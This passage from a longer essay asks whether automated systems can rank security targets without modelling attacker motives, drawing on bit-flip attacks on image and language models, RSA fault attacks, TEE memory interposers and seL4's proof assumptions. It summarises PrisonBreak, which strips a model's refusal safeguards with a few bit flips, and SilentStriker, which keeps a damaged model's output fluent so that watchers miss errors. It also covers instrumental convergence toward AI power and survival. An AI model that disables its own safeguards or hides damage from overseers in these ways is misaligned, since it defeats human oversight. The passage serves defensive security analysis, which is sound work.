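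Neither paper compares two lists of bits from the same network, so some of the difference may come from the networks. The difference is probably too large to come entirely from them, because the 2019 paper reports that general damage to ResNets spreads fairly evenly over the layers.

A test for general damage can also miss the quickest way to cause it. In a comparison on ResNet-20, the general search took 28 flips to reduce accuracy to about 10%, while the search that put every image in one chosen category took four. A defender who ran only the general search would have thought an attacker needed several times more flips than they did. Protecting only the layer that one test singles out is not enough either. When Rakin and colleagues made the last layer impossible to change, all three targeted attacks still worked, needing fewer than 30 extra flips.

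When a model has few categories, a machine can try every objective of this kind. The team did this for ResNet-20, whose ten categories give 90 ways to mistake one for another. Most of these mistakes took only one to a few bit flips to cause. A model with 1,000 categories has 999,000 such pairs, and the team tested one, picked at random.

### Language models

Language models are much larger, but *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single bit flip can bring a model's accuracy close to zero. The critical bits were spread over many layers and types of weight, and flips found using one task also reduced performance on others. If this holds generally, an automated search could find many dangerous bits without information about what a model's owner uses it for.

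Some search methods have trouble finding such bits. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on three language models with 8-bit weights, flipping each method's 64 highest-ranked bits one at a time. Two methods use only the weights or made-up inputs, while the other three run 16 passages of real text through the model. The table shows how many of the 64 flips cut accuracy on a multiple-choice exam by at least a tenth of its original value.

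| Search method | Real text used | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-DNL | No | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| GDF | Yes | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | Yes | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Progressive bit search | Yes | 4 | 5 | 45 |

Real text greatly improved two of the methods but didn't guarantee success. AttentionBreaker found damaging bits almost everywhere it searched in two of the models but none in Gemma, where progressive bit search found five. A developer who had tested Gemma with any of the other four methods would have concluded that single flips could not damage the model.

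Developers often add parts to an existing language model so that it can handle images. Wang and colleagues flipped the bits at the same positions in nine such models without searching again, and many of the flips were still harmful. On the three models built from Llama-2-7B, each of AttentionBreaker's 64 bit flips cut accuracy by at least half.

A test that measures only accuracy can rate a harmful bit flip as nearly harmless. With progressive bit search, at least 14 of the 64 flips in Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half the exam questions, even though its accuracy fell by less than a tenth.

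As with images, more specific goals need different numbers of flips. *SilentStriker* (2025) notes that an earlier attack, GenBFA, did severe damage with three flips but often produced obvious nonsense. The attack in *SilentStriker* must also keep the damaged model's writing fluent, and takes about 50 flips. In a survey of such attacks, *TFL* (2026) describes PrisonBreak, which needs fewer than 25 flips to disable the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. The models and methods differ too much for these numbers to rank the goals by difficulty.

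Language models would pose an extra problem for a mind-blind system. The system seems to need samples of human writing to search a model well, and the model itself contains a great deal of information about how people think and write. The search uses only losses and gradients, but its developers would have to make sure that the system learned nothing else from the model.

### The same graphics card with a different target

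In 2025 Lin and colleagues suggested that attackers might target the page tables that graphics cards keep in their own memory, instead of weights. *GPUThor* describes three later attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that changed these page tables and took control of the whole computer, though GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with a hardware safeguard called the IOMMU switched off. GeForge found 18 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, hardly more than the 16 found by GPUHammer, so it achieved far more mainly because of its choice of target.

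NVIDIA advises its customers to switch on error correction, which stores extra bits with each 16-byte block of data so the card can repair any one flip in the block and detect any two. This changes which flips matter, because the only flip in a block is harmless even if it hits the top exponent bit, while two or three flips in less important bits of the same block may be dangerous. In tests with error correction off, *GPUThor* reports 387 cases of two flips in one block and two cases of three.

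Which flips count as critical then depends on the test. Two flips in a block make the card stop until someone resets it, and on an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused this about once an hour. For an owner who needs the card to keep running, that is a successful attack. If the test is whether the card ever uses false data, triple flips are the obvious danger, because error correction can change them to a wrong value without reporting an error. Double flips can also make the card use false data, because it takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting one and keeps using the corrupted data during that time. The researchers took control of an A6000 despite its error correction.

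A machine could work out each of these results from the correction rules and the card's behaviour, but not whether the card's owner would rather have a crash or a wrong answer.

### Has the author of the test already done the reasoning?

All of these searches needed a test for success, but none used a model of what attackers want. A sceptic could reply that whoever wrote each test had already thought about goals and left only the calculations to the computer.

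Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), *ObfusBFA*, looked at flips in program code instead of weights. They took a library of mathematical routines that neural networks use and reversed each of its 154,554 conditional jumps, the points where a program chooses between two paths. When they ran an image-recognition network on the altered library, 85 of the changes lowered its accuracy and 148 made it crash or run out of time. The remaining 99.8% had no visible effect. Their defence does not treat a bit as critical if flipping it only causes a crash. That may be sensible for a program that sorts photographs, but in a system that steers a car, a crash could be the worst result. Including crashes raises the number of critical jumps from 85 to 233. Whether to count them is therefore a judgement about harm, which people made rather than the machine.

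Finding the right bits is more than arithmetic, though, contrary to the sceptic's view. A person can ask for hens to be classified as geese without knowing any of the 27 bit flips that would cause it. The test specifies the result, and the search has to find the flips that produce it. This was the difficult part of the problem, as the failure of 100 random flips shows.

The people who wrote the tests also did not always have to think about attackers. An operating system's access rules also protect programs from each other's mistakes. Progressive bit search compares a network with its own earlier behaviour, so the specification can be produced automatically by running the undamaged network. To write broad tests like these, people mostly need to decide only that the system should keep working as it did.

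The objection is stronger when the goal is specific. Nobody can list every kind of bad behaviour in a language model the way they can list 90 pairs of image categories. *PrisonBreak* depended on someone realising that a model's refusals were worth attacking. But the model's owner could have supplied the same test, because she knows she wanted the model to refuse. The fluency requirement in *SilentStriker* is harder to derive from the owner's wishes, because it relies on an idea about the people watching the system, that they notice nonsense but overlook errors in good prose. A person can write this idea as a formula and give it to a mind-blind system, but the system would have little reason to think of it on its own.

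A success test also doesn't measure how much a successful attack matters. Rakin and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a high speed limit sign. The search treats this as another pair of categories, like hens and geese, and causing the mistake might well take the same number of flips. The car's owner can explain why misreading the sign is worse without knowing who would want to cause it.

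## Choosing which key or secret to target

People who design an encryption scheme usually can't know what its users will send or who will try to read their messages. One user may encrypt love letters and another the plans for a factory, and an eavesdropper may want a whole message or a single digit of it. In the 1980s, cryptographers addressed this by writing tests for whether an attack succeeds that cover every such goal at once.

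### Security against every question about a message

In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) give the example of two people playing cards over the telephone. The game is spoiled if a player can work out even the suit or colour of an encrypted card. A public-key scheme lets anyone encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. In the schemes of the time, the same card always produced the same ciphertext (the encrypted form of a message), so a player could encrypt all 52 cards and see which one matched. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme chooses randomly among many encodings of each bit, so the same card looks different each time.

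They also defined what the scheme should achieve. Let *m* be the message and *f* any function of it, such as the last digit of a price. An attacker who knows how likely each message is, but hasn't seen the ciphertext, does best by guessing the most likely value of *f*(*m*), and is right with probability *p*. Suppose the attacker can choose *f*, and then sees the ciphertext before guessing. The scheme has *semantic security* if, for every *f* and every distribution of messages, no efficient attacker does noticeably better than *p*. If the message is a card from a shuffled pack, *p* is 1/4 for the suit, 1/2 for the colour and 1/52 for the card itself, and seeing the ciphertext must not noticeably improve any of these chances.

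The definition applies "for every *f*", so the designer doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. If an attacker wants to know whether a message mentions a merger, the relevant *f* equals 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The definition covers this function even if the designer never thought of it, and it also covers functions that no computer could calculate.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that there is no need to test every function separately. It is enough that no efficient attacker can find two messages whose encryptions he can tell apart. If the ciphertext helped him guess some *f*, his guesses would differ between some pair of messages, and he could use that difference to tell their encryptions apart. This lets a mind-blind system replace an endless list of possible motives with one mathematical problem.

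The definition still assumes that the attacker has limited computing power and only listens to the line. An attacker who can also alter messages requires a stricter test, whatever he wants to learn.

### Why a meaningless forgery counts

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. In the RSA scheme, the public key consists of a number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. A signature *S* on a message *x* is valid if *Sᵉ* leaves the remainder *x* when divided by *N*, written *Sᵉ* mod *N* = *x*. Real values of *N* have hundreds of digits, but in a small example with *N* = 77 and *e* = 7, the signature on the message 2 is 30, because 30⁷ mod 77 = 2.

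A forger can produce a valid pair without the secret key by choosing the signature first. If he picks 5, he calculates 5⁷ mod 77 = 47, so 5 is a valid signature on 47. He has no control over the message, and 47 may mean nothing. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) use the term *existential forgery* for forging a new signature on at least one message, however nonsensical. They accept that it may be only "a minor nuisance", but they still count it as a break.

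Whether 47 is nonsense depends on how people use the scheme. If the messages are English sentences encoded as numbers, almost every number is gibberish, but if they are amounts of money, 47 is as meaningful as any other number. A scheme that prevents all forgeries is safe in both cases, so its designer doesn't need to know how people will use it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also rank the ways of breaking a signature scheme. The worst is computing the secret key, followed by finding another method that signs any message, forging a signature on one message chosen in advance, and existential forgery. With the toy key, a forger who wants a signature on 6 can ask the owner to sign 2 and 3, which gives 30 and 38. He multiplies them and gets 1,140 mod 77 = 62, a valid signature on 6.

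This ranking doesn't depend on motives, because an attacker who can do one of these things can also do everything below it. But it only compares breaks of a single scheme, so it can't show which of two owners a break would harm more. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid that problem by ruling out even the mildest break. Assuming that factoring large numbers is hard, they prove that no attacker can efficiently forge a signature in their scheme, even if the owner, like a notary, first signs any messages the attacker chooses.

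### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, applied the same kind of definition to a whole system with many users. Suppose a payroll clerk and a visitor share a computer. Take any sequence of commands that the two might type, delete the clerk's commands and run the rest. If the visitor always sees exactly what he would have seen with the clerk's commands included, the clerk does not interfere with him. In general, a group of users *G* is *noninterfering* with a user *u* if, for every sequence of commands *w*,

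Output(*u*, *w*) = Output(*u*, *w* without the commands of *G*).

The visitor might want to know what the managers earn, or only whether the clerk is at work today. The rule prevents him from learning either, because it covers every sequence of commands and every difference in what he sees. It would even forbid a "disk full" message caused by the clerk's files. But it covers only what is defined as the system's output. The leakage contracts for processors similarly compare two runs, but they also include traces in the cache.

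### What people still have to supply

Noninterference can't show that the clerk's work should be hidden from the visitor. Goguen and Meseguer describe four stages in making a system secure: find out what a particular community needs, state those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and prove that the model meets the requirement. They say only the proof is purely mathematical, and that organisations differ in what they need.

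People often state their security requirements by labelling data. *Learn from Your Faults* (Saha, Alam and colleagues, 2023) explains the usual method, which labels secret data "high" and public data "low". A program leaks secret data if two runs with the same low inputs but different high inputs produce different low outputs.

A machine can work out some of the labels itself. Saha and colleagues study fault attacks, in which someone deliberately disturbs a chip to learn its key. For protected ciphers, they use an earlier result that a fault leaks about H(*K*) − H(*f*) bits, less a small constant. H measures uncertainty in bits, *K* is the key, and *f* is the change that the fault made inside the cipher. If the attacker knows exactly what changed, H(*f*) is zero and he learns nearly the whole key. So *f* has to be secret too, even though an attacker would want it only to find the key. People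 need to label only the key as secret, and a machine can use the formula to label *f*.

They also have to say which leaks they will accept. For example, a login screen must reveal whether a password was right. A signature is public and depends on the secret key, so a rule that nothing public may depend on the key would forbid signing.

Message length is a less obvious case. Goldwasser and Micali's definition assumes that all possible messages have the same length. Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time, so "yes" gives a ciphertext one and a half times as long as "no", and an eavesdropper who knows the answer is one or the other can tell which from the length. The textbook chapter *Cryptography* quotes a line of theirs from 1982: "A good disguise should not reveal the person's height". Users can hide the length by padding every message to the size of the longest, but this could be very wasteful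 if some messages are single words and others are films, so somebody has to decide whether hiding the length is worth the extra data.

### How one faulty signature reveals an RSA key

Once people have labelled a key secret, physics and algebra can be enough to find an attack on it. *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001, expanded from a 1997 paper) shows how a single computing error can expose an RSA key.

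To sign a message *x*, a device calculates *xᵈ* mod *N*, where *d* is a secret exponent. Most implementations do this separately for each of the two primes and then combine the halves, which is about four times faster. With *N* = 77, the primes are 7 and 11, and *d* is 43. The attack on the message 2 goes as follows:

1. The correct halves are 2 (modulo 7) and 8 (modulo 11). The only number below 77 that leaves these remainders is 30, the correct signature.
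2. A fault changes the second half from 8 to 9. In binary this is a change from 1000 to 1001, a single bit flip. The device combines 2 and 9 and outputs the signature 9.
3. Someone who knows the message and the public key calculates 9⁷ − 2 = 4,782,967. The faulty signature is still correct modulo 7, so 7 divides this number. It is wrong modulo 11, so 11 does not.
4. The greatest common divisor of 4,782,967 and 77 is therefore 7. Dividing 77 by 7 gives the other prime, and from the two primes the attacker can calculate *d* and sign anything.

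The original attack also needed the correct signature on the same message, and found the factor from gcd(30 − 9, 77) = 7. The mathematician Arjen Lenstra noticed that the attacker can use the message instead of the correct signature. The attacker has to know exactly what number the device signed, so the simple attack can fail if the device adds random padding before signing.

Any error works here as long as it affects only one of the halves, whereas in a page table entry only some bit positions are useful to an attacker. All ten wrong values modulo 11 reveal the factor 7, and a wrong value modulo 7 would reveal 11. If both halves are wrong, the calculation gives 1 and the attacker learns nothing from it.

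To find this attack, a machine would need three facts: *d* is secret, signatures are public and a calculation can go wrong. None of them concerns what anyone would do with the key. People took nearly two decades after RSA was published to find the attack, which suggests that they had trouble thinking of errors as a security problem. Boneh and colleagues suspect that engineers who prevent errors in satellite computers may not realise that cryptography needs the same techniques. The simplest defence is for the device to check each signature before releasing it. In the example, it would calculate 9⁷ mod 77, get 37 instead of 2, and withhold the signature.

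The number of errors an attacker needs varies greatly between schemes. With typical key sizes, Boneh and colleagues estimate about 1,000 faulty signatures for RSA when the signature isn't computed in two halves. They estimate about 10 faulty runs for Fiat–Shamir and 10,000 for Schnorr, two schemes for proving identity. A defender could use these estimates to rank the schemes by how easily they break, without a model of attackers.

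Boneh and colleagues also made one judgement about incentives, that sensors in smartcards probably made useful faults more expensive to cause than they were worth. Algebra can't support this judgement, because it depends on what the card protects and who wants it.

### Searching for faults automatically

Many systems encrypt data with a block cipher, which scrambles a block of 64 or 128 bits in repeated rounds using a secret key. A fault can hit any combination of the bits, so a 128-bit block has 2¹²⁸ possible fault patterns, and most of them don't help an attacker. Saha, Mukhopadhyay and Dasgupta point out in *ExpFault* that deciding which faults are exploitable is not trivial. With the widely used cipher AES, researchers took eight years to get from the first fault attack to an optimal one.

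In 2023, Guo, Saha and colleagues, in *ExploreFault*, automated the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a higher reward. The program builds a fault pattern one bit at a time. A simulator applies the pattern to the cipher for many random messages and records how the internal state differs from the correct one in a late round. If these differences look random, the fault probably reveals nothing. A statistical test gives a score *l* for how far they are from random, and a score above 4.5 rules out chance with more than 99.999% confidence. In the basic version, the reward for a pattern of *n* bits is

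reward = *n* if *l* is at least 4.5, and a fixed penalty otherwise.

Larger patterns earn a larger reward because Guo and colleagues count every subset of an exploitable pattern as exploitable, so one large pattern covers many small ones. They later made the reward grow exponentially with *n* and calculated it only for finished patterns, because the basic version learned too slowly.

Within 12 hours, the program found all the known types of exploitable fault in AES. It also found a new one in GIFT, a cipher for small devices, in which people had found only two types since its publication in 2017. Guo and colleagues used the ExpFault tool to confirm that the new fault reveals the key. They needed this check because the reward measures only whether a fault leaves a visible statistical pattern and how many bits it covers. A pattern can be visible without revealing the key, and real equipment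 may be unable to alter exactly those bits.

The choice of statistical test also affects what the search can find. A fault in one byte of AES scored only 2.36 when each byte of the state was tested separately, so it would have been counted as harmless. The same fault scored 207.56 when bytes were tested in pairs.

An attacker can still find a chip's key in some cases when the chip withholds any faulty result, which is a protection manufacturers often use. If the attacker forces one internal bit to 0 and the chip still gives the right answer, the bit was probably 0 already, and many such observations can be used to find the key. Saha and colleagues therefore test whether the ciphertexts depend on the secret, instead of whether they contain errors. They trained neural networks to tell apart ciphertexts produced with different keys or faults, and their method detected every published attack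 on the protected designs they tried.

Researchers are automating more of the work. *GlitchLab* (2026) presents an optimiser for causing faults in physical hardware, and *Deep Learning-Assisted Improved Differential Fault Attacks on Lightweight Stream Ciphers* (2026) applies machine learning to another family of ciphers.

ExploreFault's reward doesn't depend on what data the cipher protects, so this kind of search can find the best way to attack a given key but can't choose between keys.

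### Which of many keys matters most

Definitions that cover every attacker goal make ranking unnecessary only while a defence holds against all those goals. A company with thousands of keys and limited time to protect them has to decide which to protect first.

One way to choose a key is by how much else depends on it. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities, organisations that sign certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. Boneh and colleagues note that an authority guards its signing key closely because anyone who has it can issue fake certificates. Less depends on the key of an individual web server, and less still on a session key, which protects a single connection for a short time.

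Suppose a company has its own root signing key, which vouches for 20 servers, and each server handles 10,000 sessions a day. A thief who has the root key and can intercept traffic could impersonate any of the servers, which puts 200,000 future sessions a day at risk. Stealing one server's key puts 10,000 a day at risk, and stealing a session key puts only one session at risk. A program could compute these counts from the design of the network, without asset values or an attacker model. It would have to distinguish new sessions from old ones, because a stolen root key lets the thief fake new connections but doesn't by itself decrypt old ones. A defender could use a similar count to rank the mathematical assumptions that the keys rely on.

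This method fails when two keys have the same technical position. For example, two databases might run the same software on identical servers, with the same number of users and a separate key for each, but one holds the payroll and the other holds invented test records. If the description of the network stays the same when the two keys swap places, no calculation based on that description can rank one above the other. More computing power would not help, because the description doesn't include what each database holds.

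Reading the databases may not help much either. Good test data looks like real data, with plausible names and salaries. Even if a machine could identify the invented records, it would need some information about people to determine why the real salaries matter more.

Ranking keys by how many systems depend on them can also produce the wrong order. A root key in a test laboratory might authenticate 5,000 machines that the company plans to wipe, while the payroll key protects one database. The laboratory key would rank first, even though an attacker who stole it would gain control only of disposable machines.

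The company's owner can correct both mistakes by giving the payroll a high asset value and the test systems a low one. But she may not know everything her valuation should cover. Developers sometimes copy the real records into a test database, and then its key matters as much as the payroll key. A machine that can read both databases could compare them, find the copy, and give both keys the same value.

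## Choosing which assumption to break

A defender can count what depends on an assumption much as she counts what depends on a key. Every security proof relies on assumptions about the machine, and an attacker who makes one of them false can defeat the security it guarantees without finding a mistake in the proof.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. It comes with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what its developers took for granted in that proof.

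### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

One assumption on the list is that the hardware works as the proof's model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it. If a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. Rowhammer breaks the same assumption, but an attacker can cause it on purpose.

Another entry concerns the boot code, which helps bring the kernel into its initial state. The proof covers only what happens afterward, so it leaves out about 1,200 lines that programmers would normally count as part of the kernel.

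The developers also assume that devices access only the memory they are supposed to. Some devices, such as network cards, can read and write memory without going through the processor, so a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The proof therefore holds only if there are no such devices or they behave correctly. In practice, somebody also has to verify the software that controls them.

The entry on side channels affects only the proof of confidentiality, which shows that secrets don't leak. The developers assume that their hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel, but they acknowledge that it leaves some out, such as timing.

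The developers argue that a list like this greatly reduces the work needed to trust a system, because people can check a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. Someone still has to decide which items to check first.

### Four ways to rank assumptions

There are at least four questions a defender could use to put assumptions in order:

1. How many guarantees fail if the assumption is false?
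2. How likely is it to fail physically?
3. What does it cost to break?
4. What is a break worth to someone?

Only the fourth question needs asset values or an attacker model. A machine could answer the first from the structure of the proof, the second from measurements, and the third from a list of equipment and prices.

Suppose a simple system offers three guarantees: confidentiality, integrity (nobody can alter data without permission) and availability (the system keeps running). It relies on four assumptions, and the table shows which guarantees fail when each assumption is broken.

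| Assumption | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Guarantees lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory keeps its contents | Fails | Fails | Fails | 3 |
| Boot code is correct | Fails | Fails | Fails | 3 |
| Devices are confined | Fails | Fails | Holds | 2 |
| No timing leaks | Fails | Holds | Holds | 1 |

Devices score 2 on the assumption that a misbehaving device can copy and alter stored data but can't stop the system. If it could overwrite the kernel, as the seL4 developers warn, availability would fail too, and three assumptions would tie for the highest score. A machine could settle this by working out which memory each device can reach. It would have to do this for each computer, because the developers say they haven't proved every property for every platform and configuration.

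Memory and boot code tie for first place in the count, but the second question might separate them. Boot code runs once, when the machine starts, and engineers can examine all of it in advance. Memory has to keep its contents for as long as the machine is on, and Kim's team produced errors in most of the modules they tested. On a computer with chips like those, memory is probably the weaker of the two, whatever the computer is used for.

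An owner can weight each guarantee *g* by how much she cares about it, *w*(*g*). An assumption's score is then the sum of *w*(*g*) over the guarantees that fail when that assumption is broken. The scores in the table give every guarantee a weight of 1. If an owner cares only about confidentiality, she sets the other two weights to zero. Every assumption then scores 1, so timing leaks move from last place to a tie for first.

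As long as the weights aren't negative, they can't put timing leaks above memory in this table, because a memory failure breaks everything that a timing leak breaks. If the table had a fifth assumption, that the power stays on, it would support only availability and tie with timing leaks at 1. The owner's values would then decide which of the two ranks higher. Someone storing secret files would put timing first, while someone running a hospital ventilator would put power first, and studying the machine couldn't show which of them owns it.

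The likelihood of failure can change the order even when the weights are equal. The assumption about timing is already false for seL4. Sison (2026) reports that earlier tests on x86 and Arm processors found some timing channels impossible to close, because the processors had no way to clear many of the internal stores that keep traces of earlier work. Multiplying the number of guarantees lost by the chance of failure gives 1 × 1 = 1 for timing leaks and 3*p* for memory, where *p* is the chance that memory fails, so memory ranks lower whenever *p* is less than a third. This calculation is crude, since an open channel doesn't mean a secret has leaked through it.

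The value of *p* is also hard to define, because bit flips are rare in normal use but not under attack. For deliberate attacks, how hard it is to make the assumption fail is a better measure than how often it fails in normal use. That difficulty depends on where the attacker starts, because someone who already has the computer doesn't need to get into the building.

### Leaving physical access out of the threat model

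Manufacturers sometimes deal with a weak assumption by excluding attacks on it from the threat model. The makers of server processors did this with attacks that need physical access.

Intel and AMD sell processors with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which keeps a program's memory encrypted and stops other software, including the operating system, from reading it. This lets a company run a program on a rented server without exposing its data to the cloud provider's software. The processor can also sign a report that lets the company check remotely that the program is running in a genuine TEE, a process called *attestation*. Intel's versions of the TEE are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

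The first version of SGX, made for PCs, protected against attacks on the memory hardware. It kept a tree of check values that showed whether anyone had altered the memory or put back old contents. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), an Intel paper first published in 2021, explains why this didn't suit servers. Each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory, but slows programs down because the processor has to fetch more check values. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel wanted to go from 512 MB of protected memory to 1 TB, which would have taken four more levels.

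Intel dropped the tree, which Johnson and colleagues describe as a trade-off between performance and security. They say the server version can't detect hardware attacks that alter or replay memory. It keeps data confidential only from an attacker who sees the encrypted memory once, not from one who watches it change.

Without the tree, Intel needed another way to deal with aliases, where two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Part of its solution was to look for aliases within the protected memory when the computer starts. This adds the assumption that memory with no aliases at startup won't acquire any later.

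### Three attacks with cheap equipment

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit placed between a memory module and its slot.

The first, Battering RAM, broke the assumption about aliases. Its interposer evades the startup check by creating aliases while the computer is running, which let the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros.

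WireTap only watches the memory traffic. Server SGX always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer who knows some of the data can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and recognise that data when it appears again. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers extracted an SGX attestation key using second-hand parts costing less than $1,000.

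TEE.fail applied the same idea to DDR5, the newer type of memory in current servers. When a program signs a message, it may look up table entries that depend on the secret key, so an observer who recognises the encrypted entries can work out the key piece by piece. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key that certifies attestations from a machine with fully up-to-date attestation status. They could then sign false reports that a program was running in a TEE. On an AMD machine, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. The attacker must also control the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes.

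Neither Intel nor AMD disputed the results. Intel replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that such attacks were outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It noted, however, that an integrity mode on some newer processors gives additional protection against aliases. Intel kept the same position in its response to TEE.fail, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, or for TEE.fail, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

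Manufacturers sometimes fix flaws that fall outside their threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another such flaw, which requires physical access, but AMD still released updates for it as an extra layer of defence. Firmware can be updated, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors that way. The difficulty of a repair may therefore have mattered as much as the threat model.

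*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a further attack, which needed no interposer. Researchers used software alone to extract the secret seed of the attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. They first ran their own code on the processor's security chip, then exploited weak access controls on the component that holds the seed. This attack threatens attestation just as TEE.fail does, but an exclusion for physical access doesn't cover it.

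### Was the exclusion about physics or about people?

Intel's account of what its encryption can do is a physical judgement, and the attacks confirmed it. Its engineers also knew that memory hardware could be attacked, because the PC version had protected against such attacks. They could drop that protection only if something else kept attackers away from the memory. For servers, the data centre was meant to do this.

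Johnson and colleagues say cloud companies wanted to be able to tell customers that they need not trust their host. But if the threat model excludes physical attacks, customers still have to trust the host not to open the server, because a locked building keeps out strangers but not the company that runs it. Trusting a large cloud company may be reasonable, since it has a reputation to lose. That is a judgement about access and motive, even though motive isn't part of the threat model.

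The same judgement is wrong for some blockchain networks. Chuang and colleagues explain that many of these networks admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is. The processor and the attack are the same as in a data centre, but the operator can keep the server at home and may profit from cheating. One of the systems they broke, BuilderNet, helps assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars each month. A dishonest operator could use the secrets from a TEE to place their own trades ahead of other people's without being noticed.

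Some of these networks also relied on the belief that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory. This was a physical claim, and the cost was wrong by a factor of more than 170, measured against the earlier estimate. A mind-blind system with access to parts catalogues could have questioned it. But even the right price wouldn't have shown which operators would think the attack worth making.

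Customers can avoid part of this problem by checking who controls a machine. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, pointed out before the three attacks that an attestation doesn't identify the operator. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes and proposes that organisations sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor they manage. A customer then compares this identifier with the one in the attestation, so an attacker can't pass off a processor at home as one in a bank's data centre. The check adds about five milliseconds.

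A system that doesn't know what attackers want could make this comparison, but the scheme doesn't cover attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. Customers therefore still have to decide which organisations to trust, mostly on grounds unrelated to processors.

### Could a proof cover the physics too?

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who, with the physicist Max Tegmark, has argued for provably safe AI, would like to replace some physical assumptions with proofs. He notes that chip companies use formal methods mostly to check digital circuits. He thinks a full answer to Rowhammer will probably need a formal model of the memory chip that includes its materials and electromagnetic behaviour. Engineers could use the model to find every dangerous access pattern, then automatically translate each program into an equivalent one that never produces such a pattern. He accepts that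 this would not be easy.

The work would suit a mind-blind system very well, because it is all physics and mathematics. If it succeeded, "memory keeps its contents" would be proved from the model rather than assumed, for the programs it covered. The proof would still depend on every chip matching the model, and Kim's tests showed that real chips vary widely. The model would also have to include interposers to cover TEE.fail, and rewriting programs to avoid dangerous access patterns would not stop someone from reading the memory traffic.

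Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs can give strong guarantees about the physical world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to show that it was free of certain internal faults, but this proved nothing about the landing. He cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software. He also thinks it would take continuous physical inspection to know that a machine is the one described in a proof.

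TEE.fail supports his worry about identity. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from one computer as if it came from another. His argument from complexity is less convincing for memory chips. His main examples involve modelling human bodies and minds, whereas engineers design a memory chip to behave predictably and can test it repeatedly. Supporters of formal verification reply that many of their proposals are narrow, such as proving that tampering will make a device erase its keys. That is a far smaller task than modelling a person, but the proof still depends on the tamper sensor working as modelled.

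Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods. But he says that anyone offering a safety proof that relies on a model of the world still has to convince him that the model is accurate enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling directly, asking what people are worried about and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

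A proof can help with threat modelling, since the seL4 developers' list of assumptions gives people something definite to examine. The list is quite coarse, though. One entry, "the hardware works", covers cosmic rays, Rowhammer and an interposer, so a defender has to split it before the four questions can give a useful ranking.

The history of TEEs better supports Hatfield-Dodds. Intel published the limits of its server encryption in 2021, four years before the three attacks, so the networks that relied on it could have known which assumption they were making. A formal proof would have listed the same assumption. The networks needed to ask who would have the servers and whether those people could make money by opening them.

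## Ranking attacks by capabilities that serve almost any goal

An intruder who can run any code on a hospital's main server could be a thief copying patients' card numbers, a spy reading one politician's medical record, or a saboteur wiping the disks. All three need this ability first, so a defender who keeps intruders from gaining it hinders all of them without knowing which one is coming.

A *convergent primitive* is a capability that helps with almost any attacker goal. Security engineers use "primitive" for a basic ability that attackers build on. Examples of convergent primitives are running chosen code, reading and writing any part of memory, holding an administrator's credentials, and keeping access over time. A mind-blind system may be able to work out what each flaw would let an attacker do, then rank the flaws that yield convergent primitives first. Seaborn and Dullien's page-table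 attack would rank near the top because it gives access to all of physical memory.

### Instrumental convergence and a measure of power

The theory behind this ranking comes from a debate about AI agents whose goals nobody knows. Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that most of the proposed means can be seen as forms of power. Survival is one example, because an agent that has been destroyed can no longer influence anything, whatever its goal was.

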